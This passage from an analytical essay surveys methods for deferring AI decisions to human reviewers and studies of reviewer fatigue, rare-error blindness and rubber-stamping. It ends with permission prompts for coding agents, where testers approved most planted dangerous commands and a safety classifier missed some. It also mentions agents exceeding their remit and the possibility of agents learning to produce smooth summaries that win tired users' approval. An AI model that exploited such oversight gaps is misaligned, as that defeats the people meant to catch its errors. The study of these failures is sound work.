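Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which optimism fails. Text posts are equally likely to have a harm of +1 or −1 per period. Videos are harmful 95% of the time, but people watch them for only 1/96 as long as they read text posts, and the videos start arriving after a queue of text has built up. The reviewers work on the longer queue, which is always the text. With probability at least 1 − 2/T over T periods, nobody ever reviews a video. Without data, the system estimates the average harm of videos at zero and keeps them all.

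An optimistic estimate of a review's value includes only the effect on the post being reviewed, so it omits any improvement in later decisions. Suppose a video lasts 100 periods, and keeping it causes a loss of 95 units on average, while removing it causes a loss of 5. A text post lasts 9,600 periods, and reviewing one promptly avoids a loss of 4,800 units, which is more than even the most optimistic estimate for a single video. But if ten video reviews are enough to change the default from keeping videos to removing them, they reduce the loss on every later video by 90 units. Those ten reviews displace text reviews worth 48,000 units, a loss that is recovered after about 530 videos.

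OLBACID, the learning version of BACID, adds a second queue, which is used to collect labels. When a post arrives, the system calculates a confidence interval for the average harm of its type. If the interval extends clearly to both sides of zero, it is not yet clear whether keeping or removing should be the default, so the post goes into the label queue if that queue is empty. Reviewers take the post in the label queue before any other. All other posts go through the usual rule, with optimistic estimates.

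Since the label queue never holds more than one post, labelling can't crowd out the rest of the work all at once. The total is limited too. The number of label reviews is at most proportional to

K × log T / η²

where K is the number of types and η is the distance from zero of the average harm that lies closest to it. (Below a certain distance the system stops asking for labels, because keeping and removing then lead to almost the same loss.) With the paper's constants, ten types, harms that vary by about 1 unit and η = 0.5, the limit is about 21,000 label reviews in a million periods and only 24,500 in ten million.

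Learning adds several terms to BACID's regret. The largest is about K × ℓ/√T, where ℓ is the longest lifetime of a post, and all of them shrink toward zero as the period grows. In simulations, OLBACID outperformed the rule that relied on optimism alone, in line with the theory.

A platform with thousands of post types would not have enough review capacity to label each type separately, so Lykouris and Weng assume that expected losses depend linearly on a post's measured features. A label for one type then also informs the estimates for similar types. They also criticise the common practice of setting aside a fixed part of reviewers' time for labelling, because it can't respond to changes in the flow of posts and may waste capacity.

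### Reviewing to correct and reviewing to measure

A review can correct a case or help measure the class the case belongs to, and it often does both. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a single verdict decides the outcome for a post and labels it for the classifier. They say this matches Meta's practice, but leave open whether separating the two tasks would work better.

To correct errors, reviewers should see the cases that benefit most from review, but to measure how often errors occur in a class, they should see a random sample of it. If moderators see only the videos that users have reported, they learn little about the videos that nobody reported. KL-PBD avoids this bias because it chooses queries using only their confidence level and the queue, so the reviewed queries are a fair sample of their level. A designer who also picked the most suspicious queries within each level would correct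 more errors but make every level look less accurate than it is.

Measuring a class's accuracy also has no value when no plausible result would change the policy. It helps most for large classes whose accuracy could be above or below the threshold.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study measurement on its own. A firm uses a language model to predict how people would answer many different questions, and pays for some human answers to correct the predicted averages. Suppose the model predicts that 40% of all customers would buy a product. Among the 200 customers the firm asks, the model predicts 42%, but the true share is 35%. The simplest correction subtracts the 7-point difference from 40%, which gives an estimate of 33%. They use a refined version that also adjusts how much weight the predictions get.

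The error of each corrected average depends on the question's difficulty A, the variance that remains in people's answers after making the best use of the model's predictions. With n human answers, the variance of the estimate is A/n. For a question with importance w and a cost of c per answer, the best number of answers is proportional to

√(w × A / c)

A question four times as difficult should therefore get only twice as many answers. The difficulties are unknown at first, so the method estimates them as answers arrive. It requests each new answer for the question with the highest plausible reduction in error per unit of cost.

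On a survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer human answers. On artificial data, it needed up to 22.7% fewer. The saving on real data was modest partly because the number of answers a question should get grows with the square root of its difficulty. The hardest survey question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, but should get only about three times as many answers. In constructed scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, the method's error was up to 40% below that of an equal split. A team that measures many similar classes therefore loses little by dividing its labels equally. The calculation is more useful when classes differ widely in importance.

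None of these answers corrects an individual decision. The same effort spent on deferred cases would have helped particular people, so an organisation still has to decide how much of its review capacity to use for measurement.

### How many labels when errors drift

Saketos and colleagues assume that each level's accuracy stays the same throughout the period. Once a level's lower bound has passed the highest threshold, KL-PBD stops reviewing that level for good. If a software update then cuts the level's accuracy from 79% to 50%, no review will reveal the change. The policy can therefore fall into the trap described at the start of this section even after hundreds of reviews.

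Continuing to review a few random cases in every class prevents this. In 30 reviews, one would expect about 24 right answers before the update and 15 after it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. At ten reviews a month the organisation would probably notice within three months, but at two a month it could take more than a year.

No general formula gives the share of a budget that should go to such reviews, but a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose a class's error rate moves at random each month, with a standard deviation of d, and people label m random cases a month. Each label has a variance of v = p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. When drift is slow, the best running estimate has an average squared error of about d × √(v/m). Small errors in the estimate rarely change a decision, and when they do, the options were nearly equal, so the resulting loss is roughly proportional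 to the squared error. Call the constant a. If each label also displaces a correction worth b units, the total monthly loss is

a × d × √(v/m) + b × m

and it is smallest when

m = (a × d × √v / (2b))^(2/3)

With a = 1,000,000, monthly drift of one percentage point, an error rate of 10% and corrections worth 1 unit each, the best number of labels is about 131 a month, or 13% of a budget of 1,000 reviews. If drift were one-eighth as fast, or corrections eight times as valuable, the best number would be 33, or 3%. If the same decisions fell into ten equal classes that drifted independently, each class would need about 28 labels a month, and together they would use 28% of the budget.

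These figures are numbers of labels, so the share of the budget they take up depends on its size. Under the original assumptions, an organisation with 10,000 reviews would still need only 131 labels if an extra correction were worth as much as before. The earlier suggestion of a tenth for audits lies within this range, but an organisation with many small classes may need considerably more. The model also assumes gradual change, so after a known update it makes sense to move reviews from correction to measurement for a few weeks.

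### When the label is a judgement

For a value question, the label records a reviewer's judgement, which KL-PBD and OLBACID both treat as the truth. If that judgement can be wrong, their guarantees can fail even without drift.

Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and reviewers get 10% of them wrong, independently of the system. If the system is right 70% of the time on some class, a reviewer agrees with it only 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), so KL-PBD defers the class when the queue is empty. But reviewer mistakes raise the expected cost of deferral from 0.31 to 0.41, while accepting the system's answer costs 0.30. Each deferral therefore adds about 0.11 units to the expected cost, and collecting more labels doesn't correct the policy. With an empty queue, the same happens to every class with a true accuracy between about 59% and 74%. Regret can then grow in proportion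 to the number of cases, so neither the logarithmic nor the square-root guarantee holds.

If the designer knew the reviewers' error rate, both calculations could allow for it, but they would need more labels. An error rate of 10% shrinks the visible differences between classes by a fifth, which raises the number of labels needed by roughly 56%. An error rate of 25% roughly quadruples the number needed. The designer can roughly estimate the error rate by having two people judge the same cases. For example, two reviewers who each err independently 10% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions.

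Mistakes that reviewers share with each other and with the system are more serious because such comparisons can't detect them. Suppose the assistant always leaves a father's drinking out of a eulogy, half of the families would have wanted it mentioned, and every reviewer finds the result tactful. The observed accuracy is 100%, so after 39 reviews the lower confidence bound passes 69% and eulogies stop going to reviewers, although the assistant is right only half the time. The bound is misleading because a confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty of having few labels but not for errors that all the reviewers share.

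Ye and colleagues treat human answers as noisy and average several for each question. But the average converges on the view of the population that gave the answers. In a customer survey, that is the population of interest. For eulogies, labels from the company's staff would converge on what the staff find tactful. Asking 50 families about the eulogy a month after the funeral would be slow and somewhat intrusive, but if half of them objected, their answers would probably reveal a problem that any number of staff labels would miss.

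## Tests on recorded cases and simulated reviewers

Real reviewers differ in skill, have separate workloads and get worse during a long shift, but most of the rules so far treat them as one pool with a steady error rate. Testing deferral rules on working teams is expensive, so researchers usually replay recorded cases with known answers. They often also replace the reviewers with a program that makes mistakes at a chosen rate.

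### Eye scans shared between doctors and an algorithm

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test on photographs of the retina. Several doctors had independently graded each photograph from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. Doctors then discussed each photograph and agreed on a grade, which served as the right answer. A patient with grade 3 or above needs a specialist.

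The researchers estimated error rates for individual photographs. The doctors' error rate on a photograph was the share of them whose grade differed from the agreed decision, so if one of five differed, it was 20%. The algorithm's error rate was harder to estimate because it gives only one answer per photograph, and a neural network's raw scores don't reliably show how likely it is to be wrong. For each photograph, the researchers drew one doctor's grade at random. They counted the resulting referrals and had the algorithm refer the same number of photographs, choosing those it scored highest. They repeated this 2,000 times. If the algorithm got a photograph wrong in 300 of those rounds, its error rate on that photograph was 15%.

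The algorithm had the lower error rate on more photographs than the doctors did, but the doctors were better on about 5% of them.

Nobody can calculate these rates for a new patient, because doing so requires knowing the correct answer. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained two more networks to predict, from the photograph alone, where doctors would disagree with each other and where the algorithm would disagree with the doctors. They ranked the photographs by the difference between the two predictions and gave one end of the list to the algorithm and the other to the doctors. The doctors alone erred on roughly 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm alone on 4%. Splitting the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

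The budget was generous, with at least as many doctors' grades as photographs. If the algorithm handled 60% of the photographs, each remaining one could get 2.5 grades on average, and the majority decided. Part of the gain therefore came from second opinions. An organisation that can review one case in a thousand would have to leave other cases unreviewed to get second opinions.

The researchers also looked for photographs that needed no doctor. Starting with the safest, they found no algorithm errors in the first 44% of photographs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they placed the cutoff at the first error. On another set of photographs, two early errors in one of three training runs cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%.

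The networks and the error rates are long out of date. The more durable finding is that ranking by true error rates worked much better than ranking by predicted ones. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better predictions of who would err might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

### Nine fraud analysts with separate limits

Raghu treated doctors as interchangeable, whereas DeCCaF, a method by Alves and colleagues, assigns each case to a particular analyst or to the classifier. It takes the analysts' limits from a capacity matrix, which has a row for each batch of cases and a column for each analyst. Each entry is the number of cases that the analyst can take from that batch, and a zero can record a day off. The system uses the matrix only when it assigns cases, so a manager can change the matrix without retraining anything.

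DeCCaF also needs an estimate of each analyst's chance of being right on each case. Earlier methods for several experts generally assumed that every expert had answered every training case, which few organisations can arrange. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's answer per case. It trains a single model on the whole team's records, with the case's features and the analyst's identity as inputs. The model can therefore use what the analysts have in common when one of them has few records.

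A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best combination of choices within fixed limits, then assigns the whole batch. It looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions, while sending each case to exactly one decision-maker and giving each analyst the number of cases set in the matrix. Proving that an assignment is the best possible can take an extremely long time, but giving the solver more than 60 seconds did not significantly improve the results.

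Assigning the whole batch together avoids the waste that occurs when each case in turn goes to the best analyst still available. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each.

| | Chance that analyst 1 is right | Chance that analyst 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| First case to arrive | 95% | 94% |
| Second case to arrive | 90% | 60% |

Assigning cases in order of arrival gives analyst 1 the first case and analyst 2 the second, with 0.45 expected errors. Swapping them reduces this to 0.16. Analyst 1 is better at both cases, but only slightly better at the first, so her time is more useful on the second.

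Setting a separate price on each analyst's review time also solves this problem. If analyst 1 received a case only when the benefit exceeded a price of, say, 10 percentage points, the first case would go to analyst 2 and the second to analyst 1. Any price between 1 and 30 points gives the same result. A system that must assign each case at once could use such prices, whereas DeCCaF has to wait until the batch is complete.

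Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones. In this dataset, 1.1% of applications were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among a classifier and nine synthetic analysts. Each analyst was a formula that changed the right answer to the wrong one with a probability that depended on the application's features and the alert model's score. For training, the researchers sent each earlier alert to one randomly chosen analyst, which gave about 2,900 decisions per analyst.

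The main baseline, one-vs-all, trains a separate error model for each analyst. It sends each case to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst has no capacity left. The table gives the average loss per 100 alerts when a missed fraud counts as 1 and a false alarm as about 1/17.5.

| Honest applications flagged | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
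|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 15% | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |

At the higher alert rate, one-vs-all did no better than random assignment. One would expect this if it was using up the best analysts too early, but the two methods also differ in their error models, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

Across six scenarios with different alert rates and costs, Alves and colleagues report an average cut of 8.4% in misclassification cost, but their abstract doesn't name the baseline. The rounded figures for the six scenarios give an average cut of about 9% against one-vs-all and 13% against random assignment, so one-vs-all is more likely the baseline. DeCCaF was significantly better than one-vs-all in five scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms had the lowest cost and the alert rate was low, it did no better than random assignment.

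People decided about 90% of the alerts in these tests, so review was not scarce. The tighter limit was the earlier step, in which the alert model chose which applications to flag. At the lower alert rate, it flagged only 52% of the frauds. The other 48% never reached the assignment stage, so no division of alerts among analysts could have caught them.

Assigning cases by skill can also damage the best analysts' performance records, because the system may send them the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and supply new training data.

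### Putting the review share into training

DeCCaF applies the limits after training. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents CL2DC, which instead trains a system to reach a chosen coverage. The system can let the AI decide alone, pass the case to a particular expert, or combine the AI's answer with one expert's. With three experts, this gives seven options per case.

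During training, the system pays a penalty of

β × (target coverage − actual coverage)²

whenever its coverage is below the target, and no penalty otherwise. Actual coverage here means the average probability of letting the AI decide alone. If the target is 90% and the system would keep only 70% of cases, the penalty is 0.04β. The weight β grows as training continues, so a system that keeps exceeding its review share faces a growing penalty.

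The method is meant to address weaknesses in how researchers usually compare deferral systems. They train a system once, rank all the test cases by its deferral score, and move a cutoff down the list to plot accuracy at each level of coverage. A deployed system can't rank cases that haven't arrived. Zhang and colleagues also found that the same method produced quite different curves when trained for 60% coverage and for 20% coverage, so a researcher could publish whichever looked better.

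Zhang and colleagues tested CL2DC on six sets of images, three with synthetic experts and three with recorded answers from people. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of everyday objects, each synthetic expert was always right about 6 or 7 of the 20 groups of objects and wrong half the time about the rest. The recorded answers included those of three pathologists who had classified images of colon tissue with accuracies of 88%, 91% and 99%. The researchers report that CL2DC was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage on all six sets. The results with recorded answers are more convincing because nobody designed those experts' strengths to be complementary.

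The result curves run from 0% to 100% coverage, so 99% and 99.9% are almost the same point on them. The training penalty applies to average coverage, so the trained system could exceed its budget on a busy day, just as a fixed threshold would.

### Reviewers who tire

The methods above assume that a reviewer's hundredth answer is as good as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, bases each decision on the case and the number of cases the reviewer has already taken in the session. Each deferral adds one to that number, so it can make later reviews worse.

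The simulated reviewer first warms up and then tires. After ρ reviews, with ρ₁ marking the end of the warm-up, accuracy during the warm-up is

start + (peak − start) × (ρ/ρ₁)²

and afterwards it is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (ρ − ρ₂)))

where ρ₂ is the number of reviews at which accuracy falls fastest and k determines how abrupt the fall is. The reviewer doesn't recover until the next session.

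In one of the paper's example settings, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and can fall to 50%. In a session of 200 cases, the peak comes after 5 reviews and the steepest fall after 100, with k = 0.09. Accuracy is still above 94% after 50 reviews, but drops to 72.5% after 100 and 54% after 125.

The table uses this curve and an AI that is right 65% of the time, the accuracy of FALCON's classifier on CIFAR-100. It assumes that the system chooses cases for review at random. (These are calculations from the formula, not experimental results.)

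| Cases reviewed, out of 200 | Coverage | Reviewer's average accuracy | Accuracy of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 65% |
| 80 | 60% | 93% | 76% |
| 108 | 46% | 89% | 78% |
| 200 | 0% | 72% | 72% |

Even choosing cases at random works better at 46% coverage than either the AI or the reviewer alone. Reviews should stop after about 108 cases, when the reviewer's accuracy has fallen to the AI's. FALCON can do better than random choice by choosing cases that are hard for the AI.

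Zhang and colleagues use an upper and a lower limit to control how often the system defers. During training, one penalty rises when the system defers more often than the upper limit, and another rises when it defers less often than the lower limit. To get coverage of about 40%, they set the limits at 55% and 65% of cases. The upper limit works like a review budget, but it applies to the average session, not to each one. The lower limit is useful for comparing methods at the same coverage, but a manager would rarely want it because it can force the system to consult a tired reviewer who does worse than the AI.

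The tests used four image datasets and sessions of 100 or 200 cases. Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods at every coverage level they tested. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all coverage levels, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative. On the other three datasets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

FALCON's advantage on CIFAR-100 depended on how quickly the reviewer tired. Without being retrained for each fatigue pattern, it led the best alternative by 2.5 points when the reviewer hardly tired and stayed above 80% accuracy, 4.6 points under normal fatigue, and 4.2 points under rapid fatigue. When the reviewer hardly tired, sharing the work at intermediate coverage was no better than using either the reviewer or the model alone, whichever performed better.

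The researchers also tested a fatigue curve taken from real radiologists, whose correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in an older study of mammogram reading. They gave the same decline to a simulated reviewer of colon-tissue images, with a program generating every answer, and FALCON still did best.

The link between coverage and fatigue comes partly from the short sessions. A reviewer who takes 10% of 200 cases handles only 20 and never gets tired. On a large platform, reviewers can be exhausted at any coverage. At one post a minute, a Facebook moderator would review 480 posts in eight hours, even though only one post in 417 is reviewed. A deferral policy that accounts for fatigue therefore has to count the reviews each person has done, because how tired they are can't be inferred from the share of cases reviewed alone.

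### When more review lets more danger through

If reviewers tire badly enough, sending them more cases could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this possibility for AI agents that run commands and edit files on a computer. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program escalates the action, meaning it asks a person for approval.

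The reviewers in this test were simulated. Turan collected 125 actions, mostly hard cases, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. A program then played the reviewer. It caught every dangerous action during its first C reviews, after which its reliability was

the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond C)

so it fell by two percentage points per review until it reached 20%.

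| Reliable reviews, C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. Without it, the simulated reviewer would catch everything, so escalating everything would let nothing dangerous through.

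This result also depends on the order of the reviews. Even at its most tired, the simulated reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions it sees, so adding a review at the end of the session can only help. Full escalation does worse because the extra reviews tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous actions arrive. If the reviewer took the actions with the highest risk scores first, full escalation would be at least as safe as any lower rate under the same formula. An agent that needs permission to continue usually can't wait for someone to sort the day's actions, but a team working through a backlog could sort it first and avoid much of the harm.

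The escalation rates in the table are a poor guide for real systems. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas most of an ordinary agent's actions are probably harmless, so the safest rate would probably be much lower. The guard was also weak. With C = 10, the safest rate meant escalating 80 actions, eight times what the reviewer could handle reliably, because lower rates would have let even more dangerous actions through without review. Turan claims only the general shape of the relationship and proposes a study of fatigue in human reviewers.

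### Reviewers whose skill drifts

FALCON and Turan's simulation both specify in advance how reviewers tire. Real performance might also recover after lunch or improve with practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* presents a system that instead learns from records how reviewers' performance changes. One version has a separate deferral rule for each position in a session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from case to case, including whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. The system gets this feedback only for cases it deferred.

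The most realistic test used CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, and three people who had each labelled 200 of them. The researchers first simulated reviewers who followed these people's accuracy curves. Compared with a system that ignored time, the recurrent version raised the accuracy of all decisions from 90.4% to 93.7% for one annotator, whose performance fell sharply late in the session. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points.

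They then replayed the annotators' actual answers in their original order. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with so few answers the smallest could easily be chance. This is better evidence than results from a simulated reviewer, because real answers reflect which pictures people found difficult. However, it comes from only three annotators and an easy task.

Most of the benefit came from knowing when in a session the reviewer usually got worse. Withholding all feedback on the reviewer's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A team could perhaps get much of the benefit by using a simple timetable to send reviewers fewer cases at times when their records show more mistakes. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern. It added 0.58 points for one annotator during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy.

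Selective feedback also limits the data a system has on its reviewers. A system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer gets no data on whether that reviewer has recovered, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* suggests occasionally deferring a case to that reviewer to check.

Two further tests used simulated reviewers. On chest X-rays, the chance that an image with a given condition scored higher than one without it rose from 0.792 to 0.836 in a general group of readers. The researchers based the reviewers' decline over the week on a study of radiology residents but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital shouldn't expect a gain of that size. On the same 24,783 tweets that Okati and colleagues had used, accuracy rose by about 0.9 to 1.4 points with three invented patterns of drift. The reviewers in that test were as likely to be right about an obvious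 insult as about a borderline joke.

None of these tests had a review budget. The system deferred more cases when the reviewer was doing well and fewer when the reviewer was tired. With a fixed budget, the designer would also need to assign a value to review time, to decide how many of the hours when the reviewer is doing well to save for later cases.

### Programmed mistakes and missing answer keys

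Some of the gains in these tests were possible only because of how the researchers built the simulated reviewers. Alves and colleagues set the synthetic analysts' average performance close to the classifier's, because much weaker analysts would have added nothing. An organisation would need to check whether its own reviewers are that good. Zhang and colleagues trained FALCON on reviewers who followed the same fatigue formula as most of the reviewers in its tests. The formula's parameters varied, but no simulated reviewer took a break, rushed to finish before lunch, or began approving everything after noticing that the AI was usually right.

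Simulated reviewers are also less likely than real ones to make the same mistake as each other. When FALCON's simulated reviewer errs, it picks one of the wrong answers at random, so two such reviewers would seldom choose the same wrong answer on a task with 100 possible answers. A second opinion from a real reviewer therefore catches fewer mistakes than such a simulation would predict.

Every accuracy figure above also depends on a set of answers treated as correct. The retina test used the doctors' agreed grades, and CL2DC learned from consensus labels that a program calculated from the experts' answers and the classifier's predictions. With these labels, as with the majority labels in Okati and colleagues' tweet test, a lone dissenter usually counts as wrong. But when reviewers check a eulogy, the dissenter may be the only one who noticed that a line would hurt the widow.

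Turan's test comes closest to a value question, because people can reasonably disagree about how much risk an agent should take. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The majority label matched Turan's own on 74% of actions. The mismatches on the other 26% may only reflect different attitudes to risk, since there is no answer key to show who was wrong, yet the guard's safety figures treat Turan's labels as correct.

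A designer can still test some of these ideas on value questions. For example, a reviewer could see the same eulogy, lightly disguised, at the start and end of a shift. If verdicts change much more often within a shift than between two mornings, the reviewer's judgement is probably drifting. The designer doesn't need to know which verdict was right. However, this check would miss a reviewer who is tired enough to approve everything, because their verdicts would be perfectly consistent.

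## Studies of people reviewing under load

The simulated reviewers in the last section missed more errors late in a session because researchers had programmed them to. In studies of real people, another difficulty is that a good system leaves reviewers very few errors to find. If 0.3% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 1,000 at random will see about three errors.

### Rare errors and long sessions

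The vigilance decrement is a change in performance with time on a task. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a fall in sensitivity (the share of real targets a person finds) or a rise in specificity (the share of harmless cases the person correctly passes). Either change means that the person answers "nothing here" more often as time passes. The low-prevalence effect depends instead on how rare the targets are, and it can occur even when the reviewer isn't tired.

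Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made the low-prevalence effect widely known in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In later experiments, untrained people missed at least 40% of targets when targets appeared in 10% of images or fewer. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. These are the highest rates, not averages, and some of the missed targets would probably have been hard to see even if targets had been common.

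The usual explanation is that after many empty images, people inspect less of each one and answer too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had never looked near more than a third of the cancers they missed. Some misses in the laboratory may also be slips, in which people who are used to pressing the "absent" button press it before they have finished looking.

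The evidence that long sessions harm expert reviewers is weaker. Many early vigilance experiments asked people to watch for brief signals, but a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. The same is true of a flagged payment or a draft eulogy.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined the decisions of British breast-screening readers in clinical practice and did not find a vigilance decrement. Sensitivity did not fall significantly with time on the task, and false alarms became less common. A decrement seemed likely because the readers review batches of 30 to 50 women's mammograms, usually without a break, at about two women a minute. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening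 (CO-OPS)*, a trial protocol, had proposed giving the second reader each batch in a different order, so that both readers wouldn't be at their worst on the same women.

### Remedies for missing rare errors

Researchers have found few reliable remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms. Feedback on people's eye movements did not help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for certain targets made people better at finding rare ones, but that a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward.

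A deferral policy can also change how common errors are among the cases reviewers see. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, selecting cases with a good score might raise the error rate among reviewed cases to 20%. Random audits leave it at 1%, so auditors are most exposed to the low-prevalence effect.

An organisation could also plant known errors among the real cases to keep reviewers alert. Suppose 1,000 random cases contain ten errors, and reviewers catch six. Replacing 100 cases with planted errors leaves nine real errors, so reviewers would have to catch more than two-thirds of those to find more real errors than before. The evidence that they would is mixed. Bursts of frequent targets raised detection in the laboratory, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

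### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its original mode, it asks the user for permission before running most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

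Reviewers can approve nearly every command and still be paying attention. If 3% of commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all commands, but so does a reviewer who refuses 3% at random. Measuring attention therefore requires knowing which commands were bad.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

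Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were shown. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. The classifier blocked 937 commands and missed 116. The testers caught 137 of the blocked commands (15%) but only six of the missed ones (5%), so they did worse on the commands where a second check would have been most useful. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, the number blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943.

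The experiment has weaknesses as a measure of ordinary users. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The drop from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between testers, since those who had seen 50 prompts may have worked faster or approved more readily from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. It also gives no false alarm rates for this experiment, which matter because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053.

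Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it uses the August post to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers. The outside groups named in that post, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, tested defences against attacks but did not check how often people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic was more cautious about the classifier in its earlier post. The classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic says in that post that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

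Some independent evidence is consistent with the experiment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent went too far.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them for whole tasks, a far higher rate than for single commands. Part of the difference must be that plans are more often wrong, and users may reject a plan simply to ask for changes. But users are also well placed to judge whether a plan is what they want. To judge a single command, they have to work out its technical consequences in the middle of something else. The daughter in the eulogy example would probably give a more useful answer to "Should I mention his drinking?" than to a request to approve the fourteenth edit of paragraph two.

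### How developers describe their own reviewing

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could pick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

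These figures are self-reported by volunteers, so the real ones may be worse. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Nobody tested whether they do, but the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to be cautious about such answers.

Respondents also described rationing their attention. About 77% check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. In effect, each user improvises a triage policy. This is sensible if the user notices that a request is dangerous, but someone who is skimming may not notice.

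Some users cut the number of reviews themselves. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. An organisation that sets a high review share can therefore end up with a low one when users tire of approving actions and bypass the checks.

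Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a record of what the user wants. Methods that learn from reviews, such as KL-PBD, would make this mistake. If an agent is wrong half the time and its reviewers catch only 13.6% of the errors, they still approve 93% of its work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that training could make tired users even more likely to approve whatever reads smoothly. An agent trained to win their approval may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. They also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who only approve an agent's work lose the skills they need to judge it. Their case draws on decades of research into automation, but the evidence on AI agents is newer and relies partly on developers' own accounts. They consider the objection that people will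 adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds.

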